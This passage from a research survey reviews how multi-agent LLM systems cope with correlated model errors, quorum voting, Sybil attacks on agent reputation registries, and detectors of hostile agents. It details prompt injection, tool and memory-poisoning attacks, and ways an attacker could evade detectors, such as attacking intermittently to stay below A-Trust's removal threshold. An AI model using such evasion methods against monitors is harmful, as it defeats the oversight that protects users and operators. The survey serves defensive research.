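If two agents are each wrong on 30% of questions and err independently (ρ = 0), both are wrong on 9% of questions. At ρ = 0.4, both are wrong on 17.4%, and at ρ = 1, on 30%.

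The formula describes averages and doesn't give the exact accuracy of a majority vote. Even for averages, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula is exact only if all agents' errors have the same variance.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

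The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. The first five were already equivalent to 2.0. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

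When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Standard methods of combining votes, including weighting them by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and the ideal result, even when Kohli gave them the right answers to work from.

This test probably inflates the correlation because a third of its pairs were the ones people disagreed on most. On those pairs, models that share a reasonable minority reading count as sharing an error, even though departing from the most common human label isn't clearly wrong. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

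*SynthAVE* (2026) also found correlated errors among judges. It used 21 judge configurations to label e-commerce data, and the average error correlation was 0.36. The correlation was 0.53 for two judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families, so changing the family helped more than changing the prompt, but the judges' errors still overlapped a lot. Unlike Kohli's panel, the *SynthAVE* panel beat every individual judge.

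*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are worth 3.5 independent votes, and reports that the judges still shared errors whether they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. In one comparison of 100 pairs of responses, counting the judges' 1,000 votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual cutoff of 1.96 for significance. Counting each pair once gave 1.52, well below the cutoff.

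The highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. At that level, three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because if an event with a 50% chance happens, all forecasters who correctly said 50% miss by the same amount in the same direction, however independently they reasoned.

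| Measurement | Agents | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, comparing responses | 10 | about 0.2 (from the effective votes) | 3.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 (from the correlation) |

### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

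When a question has several options, it also matters whether agents that are wrong choose the same wrong option. The optimal weights for such questions assume that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on the recorded answers of several hundred models. On a leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. On a leaderboard with mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

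Agreement between two models can be much weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time and give the same answer to a four-option question. If their errors are independent and spread evenly across the three wrong options, that answer is right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39 and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, it is right only 85% of the time.

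Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Using better models may therefore reduce diversity. The leaderboards cover models from 2025 and earlier, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

### Discussion uses up independence

Agents that start out independent can lose their independence by talking to each other. If five agents are each wrong 30% of the time and err independently, all five are wrong 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time, so a group that acts only on unanimous votes rarely makes a mistake.

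In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) calculate what happens when the five agents share their views before voting. Each agent replaces its view with the group's average and votes for the side that average favors, so all five vote for whatever the majority initially believed. The initial majority is wrong 16.3% of the time, so sharing makes the group unanimously wrong 67 times as often.

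The discussion cut each agent's error rate from 30% to 16.3%, but it also made a unanimous vote weaker evidence that the answer is right. Before the discussion, the agents agreed unanimously on only 17% of questions, but were right on 98.6% of those. Afterwards they always agreed and were right 83.7% of the time. Requiring unanimity after the discussion is therefore equivalent to taking a majority vote before it, even though the recorded vote is five to none.

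He and Yu also model a gradual version, in which each agent moves a fraction γ of the way toward the group's average in every round. If the agents start out independent and add no new reasoning, the effective number of voters after t rounds is 1 + (n−1)(1−γ)^(2t). Five agents that move halfway each time count as 2 independent voters after one round and 1.25 after two. Real agents add reasoning between rounds, which slows this decline in the model but doesn't stop it.

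A group can keep some of this information by recording each agent's answer before the discussion starts and treating only those first answers as separate votes. This doesn't remove errors that agents share from their training, and it loses any corrections from the discussion.

### A quorum chosen for its differences

If similar agents fail together, a group can choose voters that have failed on different questions in the past. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a quorum chosen this way for agents that manage cloud computing systems. An agent may have permission to make a disastrous change, such as deleting a database's only working backup, so a panel of validators votes on each change before it takes effect. The validators are language models that can read the system's state but can't alter it.

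1. A program scores how much damage the change could do. Riskier changes need a larger panel (two, four or seven validators in the tests) and more approval.
2. The program picks validators one at a time. It skips any candidate whose past errors correlate too strongly with those of a validator already chosen, or whose model family or role already has its full share of the panel.
3. Each validator votes and signs its vote. An approval counts as the validator's weight times a confidence score that the system bases largely on the validator's past results, not on what the model claims.
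4. The change passes if the approvals reach the threshold and no validator in a critical role rejects it with high confidence.
5. A separate gate repeats the selection, checks the signatures, and only then makes the change.

He and Yu sketch a proof that, if nobody has compromised the gate, the signing keys or the list of validators, no change can take effect without valid votes from exactly the panel that the selection rule picks. They note that the proof doesn't show that approved changes are safe.

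For safety they rely on an experiment with 500 invented scenarios built from templates. The main results come from 370 that they had set aside for testing, with five runs of each:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
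| Diverse panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of copies did no better than a single agent, as one would expect if the copies make the same mistakes. The diverse panel approved only about two unsafe changes in 600 runs.

The two panels also differed in model strength. The copies all ran on a compact, fast model, while the diverse panel could also use two stronger ones. Specialist roles mattered a great deal too. When He and Yu gave all validators the same general instructions, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes, compared with 6.9% when they dropped the diversity requirements. The panel might do worse on unforeseen dangers, because its roles fit the test unusually well. For example, one validator specialized in backups, and one of the unsafe scenarios was deleting the only good backup.

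They also simulated stronger correlations by resampling the recorded votes. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% at ρ = 0 to 0.8% at ρ = 0.5 and 8.4% at ρ = 1. The selection rule depends on accurate measurements of these correlations, but the measurements came from only 100 calibration scenarios across three subject areas.

### When honest members approve a bad decision

He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, add shared mistakes to the classical arithmetic of quorums. Besides f Byzantine validators out of N, they allow for e honest validators that approve the same bad proposal, and u honest validators that fail to support a good one. "Honest" here means only that a validator follows the protocol. A quorum of q votes must then meet three conditions:

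- q > f + e, so that a bad proposal can't pass
- q > (N + f)/2, so that two conflicting proposals can't both pass
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good proposal can pass

If honest validators never err, e and u are zero, and with N = 3f+1 the only quorum size that meets all three conditions is 2f+1, as in the classical theory.

He and Yu illustrate the conditions with invented figures for seven validators, one of them Byzantine. If all seven are copies of one model, up to five honest validators might approve the same bad proposal, and two might fail to support a good one. No quorum works in that case, because it would have to be at least seven to block the bad proposal and at most four to pass the good one. For a panel drawn from three model families, they assume the figures fall to two and one, and a quorum of five works.

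They also prove that adding more copies can't make up for a flaw that all the copies share. If a group of copies is large enough to reach the quorum alone, and a shared flaw makes all of them approve a bad proposal 1% of the time, then the panel approves bad proposals at least 1% of the time, no matter how many copies are added.

Measuring e is hard because pairwise correlations don't determine it. Take seven agents that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two. That description fits two very different groups:

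| | All seven wrong | At least four of seven wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On 30% of questions, all seven copy one answer; otherwise they err independently | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| On 27% of questions, each errs independently 37% of the time; otherwise nobody errs | 0.03% | 6.3% |

Requiring unanimity makes the second group very safe but barely helps the first group. A panel selected by its pairwise correlations, as in Semantic Quorum Assurance, could be either kind of group.

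*The Honest Quorum Problem* contains theorems and a plan for measuring e and u, but no experiments. Measuring them requires many cases with known answers, because a panel that makes no mistakes on 300 bad proposals could still have a true error rate of about 1%. An attacker can also choose unusual proposals, on which the panel may do much worse than it did in testing.

Another theorem in the paper shows that no rule based only on votes and signatures can guarantee that an approved proposal is good. The same votes could arise whether it is good or bad, so the group needs some outside check. In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, He and Yu build such a check by counting independent instruments instead of agents. If a database stops answering, for example, it may have crashed, or a network fault may have cut it off while it still runs. Five models that read the same monitoring screen count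 as one piece of evidence about which happened. The system therefore acts only on signed readings from separate sources, such as a database query and a hardware management link, and a fixed program checks the models' reasoning from them.

In 220 live runs, this system made no unsafe change. It also blocked 20 of the 80 runs in which it should have acted, because the model had left out a required step. Adding a program that filled in missing steps recovered all 20. But when He and Yu planted a faulty rule in the system, the program led it to approve an unsafe change in all 20 runs. Without the program, the model's hesitation had happened to prevent that change. The guarantee therefore depends on people writing correct rules.

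### Limits on clone groups

A simpler defense is to cap the total influence of each group of clones, which are agents that run on the same underlying model. *MiniRep* does this before it selects the agents whose answers will count. It also doesn't count agreement between clones as independent support in its quality scores.

The effective number of voters can help set a cap on each model's influence. Suppose ten agents run on three models, in groups of five, three and two, and errors within a group have the correlation of 0.53 from *SynthAVE*. The groups are then worth 1.6, 1.5 and 1.3 votes, which reduces the largest group's share of the vote from 50% to 37%. Because five copies should have only slightly more influence than two, one vote per model would be a fair approximation.

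Under a similar rule from classical quorums, at most f agents should share a model, where f is the number of faulty agents the group can tolerate. A group of seven can tolerate two faulty agents, so if three of them share a model, one flaw in that model can exceed the limit. The rule prevents this as long as different models fail independently, but the measurements contradict that assumption.

A cap also requires the group to know which model each agent runs on. *MiniRep* assumes that it does, and argues that a registry can supply this information in a managed system. In an open system, a registry may hold only what owners choose to declare. Developer names can mislead even when owners declare them honestly. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew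 of no public link between the two. A cap based on the developer's name would have treated these models as independent.

### One attacker with many names

A clone cap doesn't stop an attacker who runs agents on several models and registers each under a different name. Using many false identities this way is called a Sybil attack. The term comes from a 2002 paper by John Douceur, who showed that such attacks are practically always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities.

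A company that runs all its own agents controls which ones vote, so the danger is greatest in groups that anyone can join. There, the requirement n ≥ 3f+1, where n is the total number of agents and f the number of hostile ones, offers little protection because the attacker can choose f. Seven honest agents can tolerate at most three hostile ones, so an attacker can break the guarantee by registering four names.

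Reputation doesn't automatically fix this. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones that rank everybody equally. A function is symmetric if a member's score depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the members are. In their proof, the attacker creates a false copy of every member and copies every rating between them. The copy of the most trusted member has the same position as the original, so any symmetric function must give both the same score.

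Scores can resist this attack if they start from particular members, as EigenTrust's do, or if each agent computes them from its own point of view. A false copy of the network then has no influence unless a real member trusts someone in it.

False names also let an agent escape its record. Instead of working off its penalties through honest rounds, it can re-register and start with a newcomer's Beta score of one half. Even a permanent exclusion lasts only until the agent takes a new name. A penalty can therefore be no harsher than the burden of starting again.

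Giving newcomers almost no trust makes it harder to gain influence through fake identities, but it also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. In a 2001 paper on pseudonyms, Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that some such disadvantage is unavoidable when participants can easily create new names.

### What a false review costs

ERC-8004 is a standard for a public registry of AI agents on blockchains. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and soon spread to two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Anyone can register an agent, and the contract lets anyone except the agent's owner or operator post a numerical rating of it. An owner can get around this restriction by sending a little money to a new account and posting from there.

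*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, covering more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as suspected Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
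| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

One rating is usually enough to change an agent's standing, because most agents have very few. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and buyers trust agents that average at least 90. An agent with n ratings averaging m needs n(90−m)/(100−90) perfect ratings to reach 90. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 therefore needs ten perfect ones, which cost about 3 cents in total on Base. The median agent needs only one perfect rating.

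The real registry is easier to manipulate because it doesn't limit ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Taking the median would prevent one extreme rating from having this effect, but an attacker could still match every honest rating with a false one. At Base's prices, 1,552 false ratings cost about $4.

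Very few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the kind of payment that agents there use.

Xiong and colleagues traced who first put money into each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers as a suspected group if their money led back to the same source. This method could flag innocent people, such as those who bought their first coins from the same exchange, and it could miss an attacker who funds each account separately. The percentages are therefore estimates, though repeated scores and near-identical labels in the largest groups suggest automation.

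According to the standard, averages over all reviewers are open to Sybil attacks, and users must decide which reviewers to trust. But no system for rating the reviewers exists yet. Little money is at stake so far. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, though that is still 259 times the cost of a false rating.

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and recommend a design change for each. They set four conditions for a trustworthy score:

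- Ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- No small group of raters can move the score arbitrarily.
- Each rating reflects a real transaction that others can verify.
- Manipulating the score costs more than it can earn.

Requiring proof of payment would help with the third condition but isn't enough by itself, because an attacker can pay its own accounts and get nearly all the money back.

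### Limiting what trust can cost

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money honest agents can lose to false identities, rather than trying to detect them. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust, in dollars, to particular other agents. A payment goes through only if a chain of these trust links connects the buyer to the seller and has enough unused trust to cover the amount.

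Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to an attacker, who creates 1,000 false identities that trust each other without limit. Every payment from an honest buyer to any of these identities must cross one of the two $10 links, so honest agents can have at most $20 at risk. If the attacker cheats a buyer, the buyer's negative feedback permanently uses up the trust that covered the payment. After $20 of fraud, no identity behind those links can receive anything from an honest buyer.

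This also makes it harder for an agent to return under a new name, since the new name has no links to honest agents. A new seller can get a first link by paying a fee to one of several trusted members, whom the system's operators choose at the start. The scheme depends on those members being honest.

An attacker can still earn larger limits through good service and then defect, but the loss can't exceed the trust the attacker has earned. An ERC-8004 score doesn't limit how much a buyer who relies on it can risk.

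Because bad feedback destroys trust, a hostile buyer could use it to cut off honest sellers. Zhang and colleagues make this expensive, because an attacker gets links into the honest part of the network only by paying honest sellers, and its bad feedback uses up those links too. Each payment can also cross only a limited number of links. If the limit is four, each dollar the attacker has paid to honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents.

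Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions and on synthetic data. Losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 false identities, as the proof requires. A typical payment cost $0.04 to $0.21 to authorize, which is small for a $50 job but large for the payments agents usually make now. The tests don't show how many honest payments the system would refuse in a real market, where many buyers and sellers have no chain of trust between them.

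SumUp, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues cite, applies the same idea to votes by limiting how many can pass through the links of a trust network. If the links between honest members and the attacker can carry only two votes, a thousand fake voters can add only two votes in total. The limit does not help when the copies are honest, because five trusted agents running on the same model would each have their own links and would all vote for the same mistake.

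## Can suspect agents be found and cut off?

A group can try to find a hostile agent and shut it out, rather than limit what it can gain. Isolation gives the agent a trust weight of zero, but it also has to block the agent's messages, which could still persuade other agents. DynaTrust moves toward isolation gradually, as an agent's record worsens. The detectors below mostly judge what agents have just written, so many can act after a single round.

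Cutting off an agent gives its vote a weight of zero, which the log-odds formula for two options assigns to an agent that is right half the time. If the agent is honest and right 80% of the time, cutting it off discards a vote with weight ln 4 ≈ 1.39, along with any arguments it would have made.

### Agents as nodes, messages as links

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, treat a group's conversation as a graph in which agents are nodes and messages are links. At the end of each round, their system takes three steps:

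1. A text encoder turns what each agent has said into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the messages on each link.
2. A graph neural network combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents it hears from, and estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker.
3. The system cuts the outgoing links of every agent it flags, so the others don't receive its messages in the next round.

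Wang and colleagues trained the network on transcripts in which they had told certain agents to attack, so every agent was correctly labeled. They tested the network against three kinds of attack. Prompt injection puts hostile instructions in an agent's prompt, a tool attack hides them in the output of a program the agent uses, and memory poisoning puts false information into the agent's memory. Attack success is the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer wrongly, so it includes honest mistakes.

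In one test, DeepSeek-V3 agents arranged in a star answered exam questions under prompt injection. Attack success was 6.7% before the agents exchanged any messages. After three rounds it was 45.8% without a defense and 7.3% with the detector G-Safeguard. G-Safeguard was trained on groups of eight agents but also worked on larger ones. It cut attack success from 50.8% to 11.5% with 65 agents and from 22.8% to 2.2% with 80.

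In all four network shapes, tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku agents had a success rate 3 to 8 points higher with G-Safeguard than without it. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this.

They acknowledge that the system acts only after some agents have absorbed the attack. That delay can matter, because in the experiments in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents could keep relaying a deceiver's false evidence after the deceiver had left.

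### Detection without labeled attacks

A detector trained on labeled attacks may recognize only those attacks, so *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains on normal conversations alone. It creates artificial attackers by adding random noise to the numbers that represent honest agents, and the trained detector scores each agent by how little it resembles the others. XG-Guard, from *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), analyzes individual words as well as whole replies. It averages over all the agents to find the conversation's theme, and an agent's anomaly score is its distance from that theme.

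The table averages Pan and colleagues' results over four network shapes. The second column shows how often XG-Guard gave an attacker a higher score than an honest agent, where 50% would be chance. The other columns show attack success after three rounds.

| Attack | Attacker scored higher | No defense | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, commonsense questions | 89.7% | 40.2% | 18.8% | 24.3% | 22.5% |
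| Prompt injection, exam questions | 93.2% | 36.8% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 20.6% |
| Prompt injection, grade-school math | 97.8% | 15.4% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Tool attack | 99.2% | 41.4% | 7.2% | 15.0% | 7.3% |
| Memory poisoning, retrieved documents | 99.2% | 22.3% | 4.5% | 11.4% | 4.3% |
| Memory poisoning, commonsense questions | 93.8% | 25.1% | 5.4% | 14.4% | 2.1% |

XG-Guard nearly matches G-Safeguard without needing labels. But the ranking rates may come from only a few cases. Nearly all the reported rates are multiples of 1/225, as they would be if each came from 15 groups with 15 attacker-honest pairs per group.

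XG-Guard always cuts off the three agents with the highest scores, and the usual test group has eight agents and three attacks, according to *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This match also gives XG-Guard an advantage that a real defender lacks. In a group with no attackers, the same rule would cut off three honest agents.

Even a system that removes the right number of agents can remove honest ones. Three attackers and five honest agents make 15 pairs, so a ranking rate of 90% means that 1.5 pairs per group are in the wrong order on average. Any such pair puts an honest agent among the three most suspect in place of an attacker. This happens in at least one group in ten, and in more if the errors are spread across groups.

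XG-Guard can show which words raised an agent's score, including phrases such as "find the personal details" and sometimes punctuation marks. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for relying on such overt cues, and tests attacks that copy the format and style of ordinary messages.

### Attacks that the detector has never seen

Zhang, Li and colleagues (*OpenEvoShield*, 2026) measured how well detectors perform over time as attacks change. They ran a group of agents for 100 rounds, introduced new variants of known attacks from round 31, and used entirely new types of attack in the last 30 rounds. G-Safeguard and the other fixed detectors learned only from the first 30 rounds, while OpenEvoShield kept updating itself.

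In the last phase, G-Safeguard detected 3.5% of the new attacks and OpenEvoShield detected 61.8%. On commonsense questions, attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time without a defense, 62.5% with G-Safeguard and 28.5% with OpenEvoShield.

The detection rates probably exaggerate the gap. OpenEvoShield can label an attack as "unknown", and a version without that label detected 0.0% of new attacks but still held attack success to 22.5%. The detection rate therefore seems to depend on this label, which G-Safeguard lacks. OpenEvoShield also receives the correct answer about each round as it updates, but a real defender would rarely know which rounds contained attacks.

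In the last phase, it falsely flagged 4.8% of honest agents, compared with 9.2% for GUARDIAN, another graph-based detector. If seven honest agents each independently run a 4.8% risk, at least one is falsely flagged in 29% of checks.

### Checking a message before it spreads

SAIGuard is designed to stop an attack before the other agents read it. It adds each incoming message to a model of the group, and a graph neural network estimates how the message would change every agent's state as it spread. A second network, trained only on clean conversations, then reconstructs those states. Its reconstruction is poor when a state is unlike those in its training data, so a large error is a warning sign.

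The alarm threshold comes from the errors in clean conversations. If their median error is 1.0 and half of the errors lie within 0.1 of it, the threshold is 1.0 + 3 × 1.4826 × 0.1 = 1.44. If clean errors followed a bell curve, about 0.13% would exceed it. Each check covers eight agents and the group as a whole, so roughly 1% of clean checks would raise an alarm. Lowering the multiplier from 3 catches more attacks but also blocks more honest messages.

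When SAIGuard raises an alarm, it keeps every agent connected. It blocks hostile messages from outside, and if a message between two honest agents has been altered, it asks the sender to write it again. Shi and colleagues argue that isolating a suspect agent can damage the group's work, especially when that agent is central. In a star network, cutting off the central agent leaves the others unable to communicate with each other.

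| Attack success | No defense | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Tool attack | 54.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Memory poisoning | 51.2% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Messages altered in transit | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

The groups' accuracy was 63.8% without a defense, 80.1% with XG-Guard and 89.8% with SAIGuard. In the memory poisoning tests, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the hostile messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were hostile.

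About four fifths of SAIGuard's lead over XG-Guard comes from memory poisoning, where XG-Guard left attack success at 39.0%. Pan and colleagues reduced it to about 4% on attacks from the same source. The two papers define attack success somewhat differently, but a tenfold difference suggests that these figures depend heavily on who runs the test.

SAIGuard's repairs also assume that the agent itself is honest and has only received bad input. For attacks on an agent's prompt, SAIGuard replaces the hostile prompt with a harmless one. That isn't possible when a hostile owner controls the agent, and a dishonest agent asked to rewrite its message can lie again.

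### Reading a model's attention

The detectors described so far compare an agent with the rest of the group or with earlier conversations. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, instead use a method called A-Trust to check each message separately for faults. A-Trust relies on attention, the mechanism that sets how much a language model draws on each earlier piece of text. A separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, processes the message, and A-Trust records how much attention each of the model's 32 attention heads gives it. Six simple classifiers use these 32 numbers to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any of the six scores is too high, the system drops the message.

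He and colleagues built a set of more than 20,000 examples, most of them with exactly one of these faults. They trained each classifier on about 3,000 examples, half with the fault it was meant to detect and half without, and tested it on the rest. The classifier for false statements was the weakest. At its best single threshold, it flagged 33% of messages that contained no factual error, so the system sends uncertain cases to another model that can search the web.

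In groups of four to six agents, the filter caught 77% to 90% of hostile messages. On questions that the group answered correctly without an attack, it flagged 7% to 10% of messages. When three of four agents were hostile, it still caught 75% to 84% of their messages. A detector that measures distance from the group average probably couldn't do this, because the hostile agents would determine the average.

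The system also keeps a record of each agent and removes any agent that has had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. In the tests, this rule identified every attacked agent and removed no agents when there was no attack. The table shows attack success for a chain of four agents answering commonsense questions that take several steps of reasoning.

| Attack | No defense | Message filter | Filter and removal |
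|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an agent's messages so that the group refuses to answer | 90.3% | 20.8% | 1.8% |
| Rewriting an agent's profile so that it makes subtle errors | 64.4% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Inserting errors into an agent's messages | 62.6% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| Telling an agent to spread misinformation | 74.6% | 47.2% | 45.3% |

The fall from 90.3% to 1.8% is the most impressive result, but it concerns refusals, which are easy to recognize. In the other three rows, every wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, and the group got 34.3% of questions wrong even without an attack. The filter removed most of the errors the attack had added in those rows, and removing the agent improved the results by only another one or two points.

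### Sixteen flags out of twenty

The rule removes an agent only when more than 80% of its last 20 queries are flagged, so an agent with 16 flags stays. In the setting above, the filter caught 83.6% of altered messages, so even an agent whose every message was hostile would average only 16.7 flags in 20. The rule still catches such an agent because it checks again after every query, and the count varies enough to reach 17.

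An agent that attacks on 12 of every 20 queries would average about 11 flags, including the occasional false one, and would almost never reach 17, so it could stay indefinitely.

He and colleagues discuss attackers who know about the system but don't test any. They reply, fairly, that the message filter still applies to every message from an attacker that mixes good and bad behavior. If the filter stops 83.6% of attacks, an agent that attacks 12 times in 20 gets only about two hostile messages through. But removal accounted for the final drop from 20.8% to 1.8%, and an agent that stays under the limit avoids removal. They also argue that the records expose even short bursts of hostile activity, but this doesn't fit their own rule, since a burst of five attacks produces a flag rate of at most 25%.

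He and colleagues argue that an attacker trying to write messages the filter won't flag would need to query the trust system repeatedly, which outsiders can't do. However, the filter reads the attention of a freely available model, and they published their code and training data, so an attacker could build a close copy and test messages on it in private. An agent inside the group may also be able to tell from the replies whether its messages arrived.

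### The one agent that is right

Detectors that look for outliers assume that most agents are right, or at least honest. In the earlier example with agents A, B and C, C persuaded A to accept the wrong answer, 15, and only B still answers 12. If two replies with the same answer have a similarity of 0.9 and two replies with different answers 0.3, then A and C each have an average similarity of 0.6 to the others, and B has 0.3. A rule like BlindGuard's would therefore cut off B, the only agent that is right.

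Some filters are designed to find and cut off suspect agents. Ju and colleagues tested one that makes each honest agent ignore the dissenting neighbor whose answer has the least support.

How often a lone dissenter is right depends on whether the agents' errors coincide. Suppose seven agents each answer two-option questions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and they split six to one, the lone agent is right only 1.4% of the time, so ignoring it does little harm. If instead one question in five is misleading, and each agent is right 30% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest, average accuracy is still 70%, but the lone agent is right in 14% of six-to-one splits. The second case is more realistic because language models share many errors.

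A lone dissenter loses the vote whether or not the group isolates it, but isolation also removes its argument, which might have changed other agents' minds, and its vote on later questions. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) addresses the related problem that majority voting after a debate suppresses minorities that hold the right answer, and looks for signs that show when to overrule the majority.

These detectors may react more to style than to the answer, since an encoder can give "the answer is 12" and "the answer is 15" very similar embeddings. Some agents that disagree with the group may therefore avoid being flagged, whether they are honest or lying.

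None of these papers' main results show how often a detector cuts off an honest agent that is right when the majority is wrong. The false alarm rates come closest, but they cover all honest agents, most of which agree with each other. Researchers could measure this rate on the existing test sets by counting only the questions that most agents initially get wrong.

A hostile agent might also try to get an honest one removed. The papers don't test this as an attack, but one A-Trust experiment comes close. An attacker altered an honest agent's messages in transit, and the removal rule expelled that agent every time, which He and colleagues count as a successful detection. Signed messages would prevent this kind of framing, but they wouldn't help B, whose own honest messages make it the outlier.

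### What a wrong removal costs the quorum

Removing an honest agent also weakens the group's guarantee of agreement. Tolerating f Byzantine members requires a group of at least 3f+1, so a group of seven can tolerate two. The table shows how different removals affect that group.

| Removed | Members left | Byzantine members left | Members required (3f+1) | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 2 | 7 | Yes |
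| One honest | 6 | 2 | 7 | No |
| One Byzantine | 6 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| One Byzantine, two honest | 4 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| One Byzantine, three honest | 3 | 1 | 4 | No |

With six members and two of them Byzantine, no quorum size works. A quorum of four is too small to rule out conflicting decisions, and a quorum of five would let the Byzantine members block every decision by staying silent.

Removing b Byzantine and h honest members from a group of 3f+1 leaves 3f+1−b−h members. The group needs 3(f−b)+1 to tolerate the f−b Byzantine members that may remain, so it has enough if h is at most 2b. A detector can therefore remove up to two honest agents for every Byzantine one it catches and still leave enough members. In a plain majority vote, where the honest agents only have to outnumber the others, the limit is one honest agent for every Byzantine one.

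False alarms are therefore most harmful when the detector misses every Byzantine member. At OpenEvoShield's false alarm rate of 4.8%, the detector would wrongly flag at least one of the five honest members in about 22% of checks. If it also missed the Byzantine members, removing one honest member would end the guarantee. Blocking one message, as SAIGuard does, is safer because the agent remains a member and can still vote.

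The members also have to agree on who is still in the group, or they will count quorums over different lists. A single trusted program that does all the removing solves this. In *SentinelAgent*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) give this job to a language model that watches the whole message graph and can intervene, and they assume nobody has compromised it. An attacker who compromised it could remove enough honest members to control every vote.

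## Do the defenses hold when the adversary adapts its messages?

Most of the filters, trust scores and detectors covered so far were tested against attackers with fixed methods. Such tests can make a weak defense look strong because the attacker cannot adapt to it.

### Why fixed attacks mislead

Researchers who defend single language models have already run into this problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defenses against either jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model into something it should refuse, or prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original papers reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and none of the 12 held up.

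Two of the defenses were much weaker against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of a model's input and tells the model to pay them extra attention. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Fixed attacks from a standard test set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. A contest with over 500 human participants also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

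A third defense, RPO, used an optimizer to find a protective prompt that stopped a collection of both known and automatically generated attacks. New attacks still got through 96% to 98% of the time.

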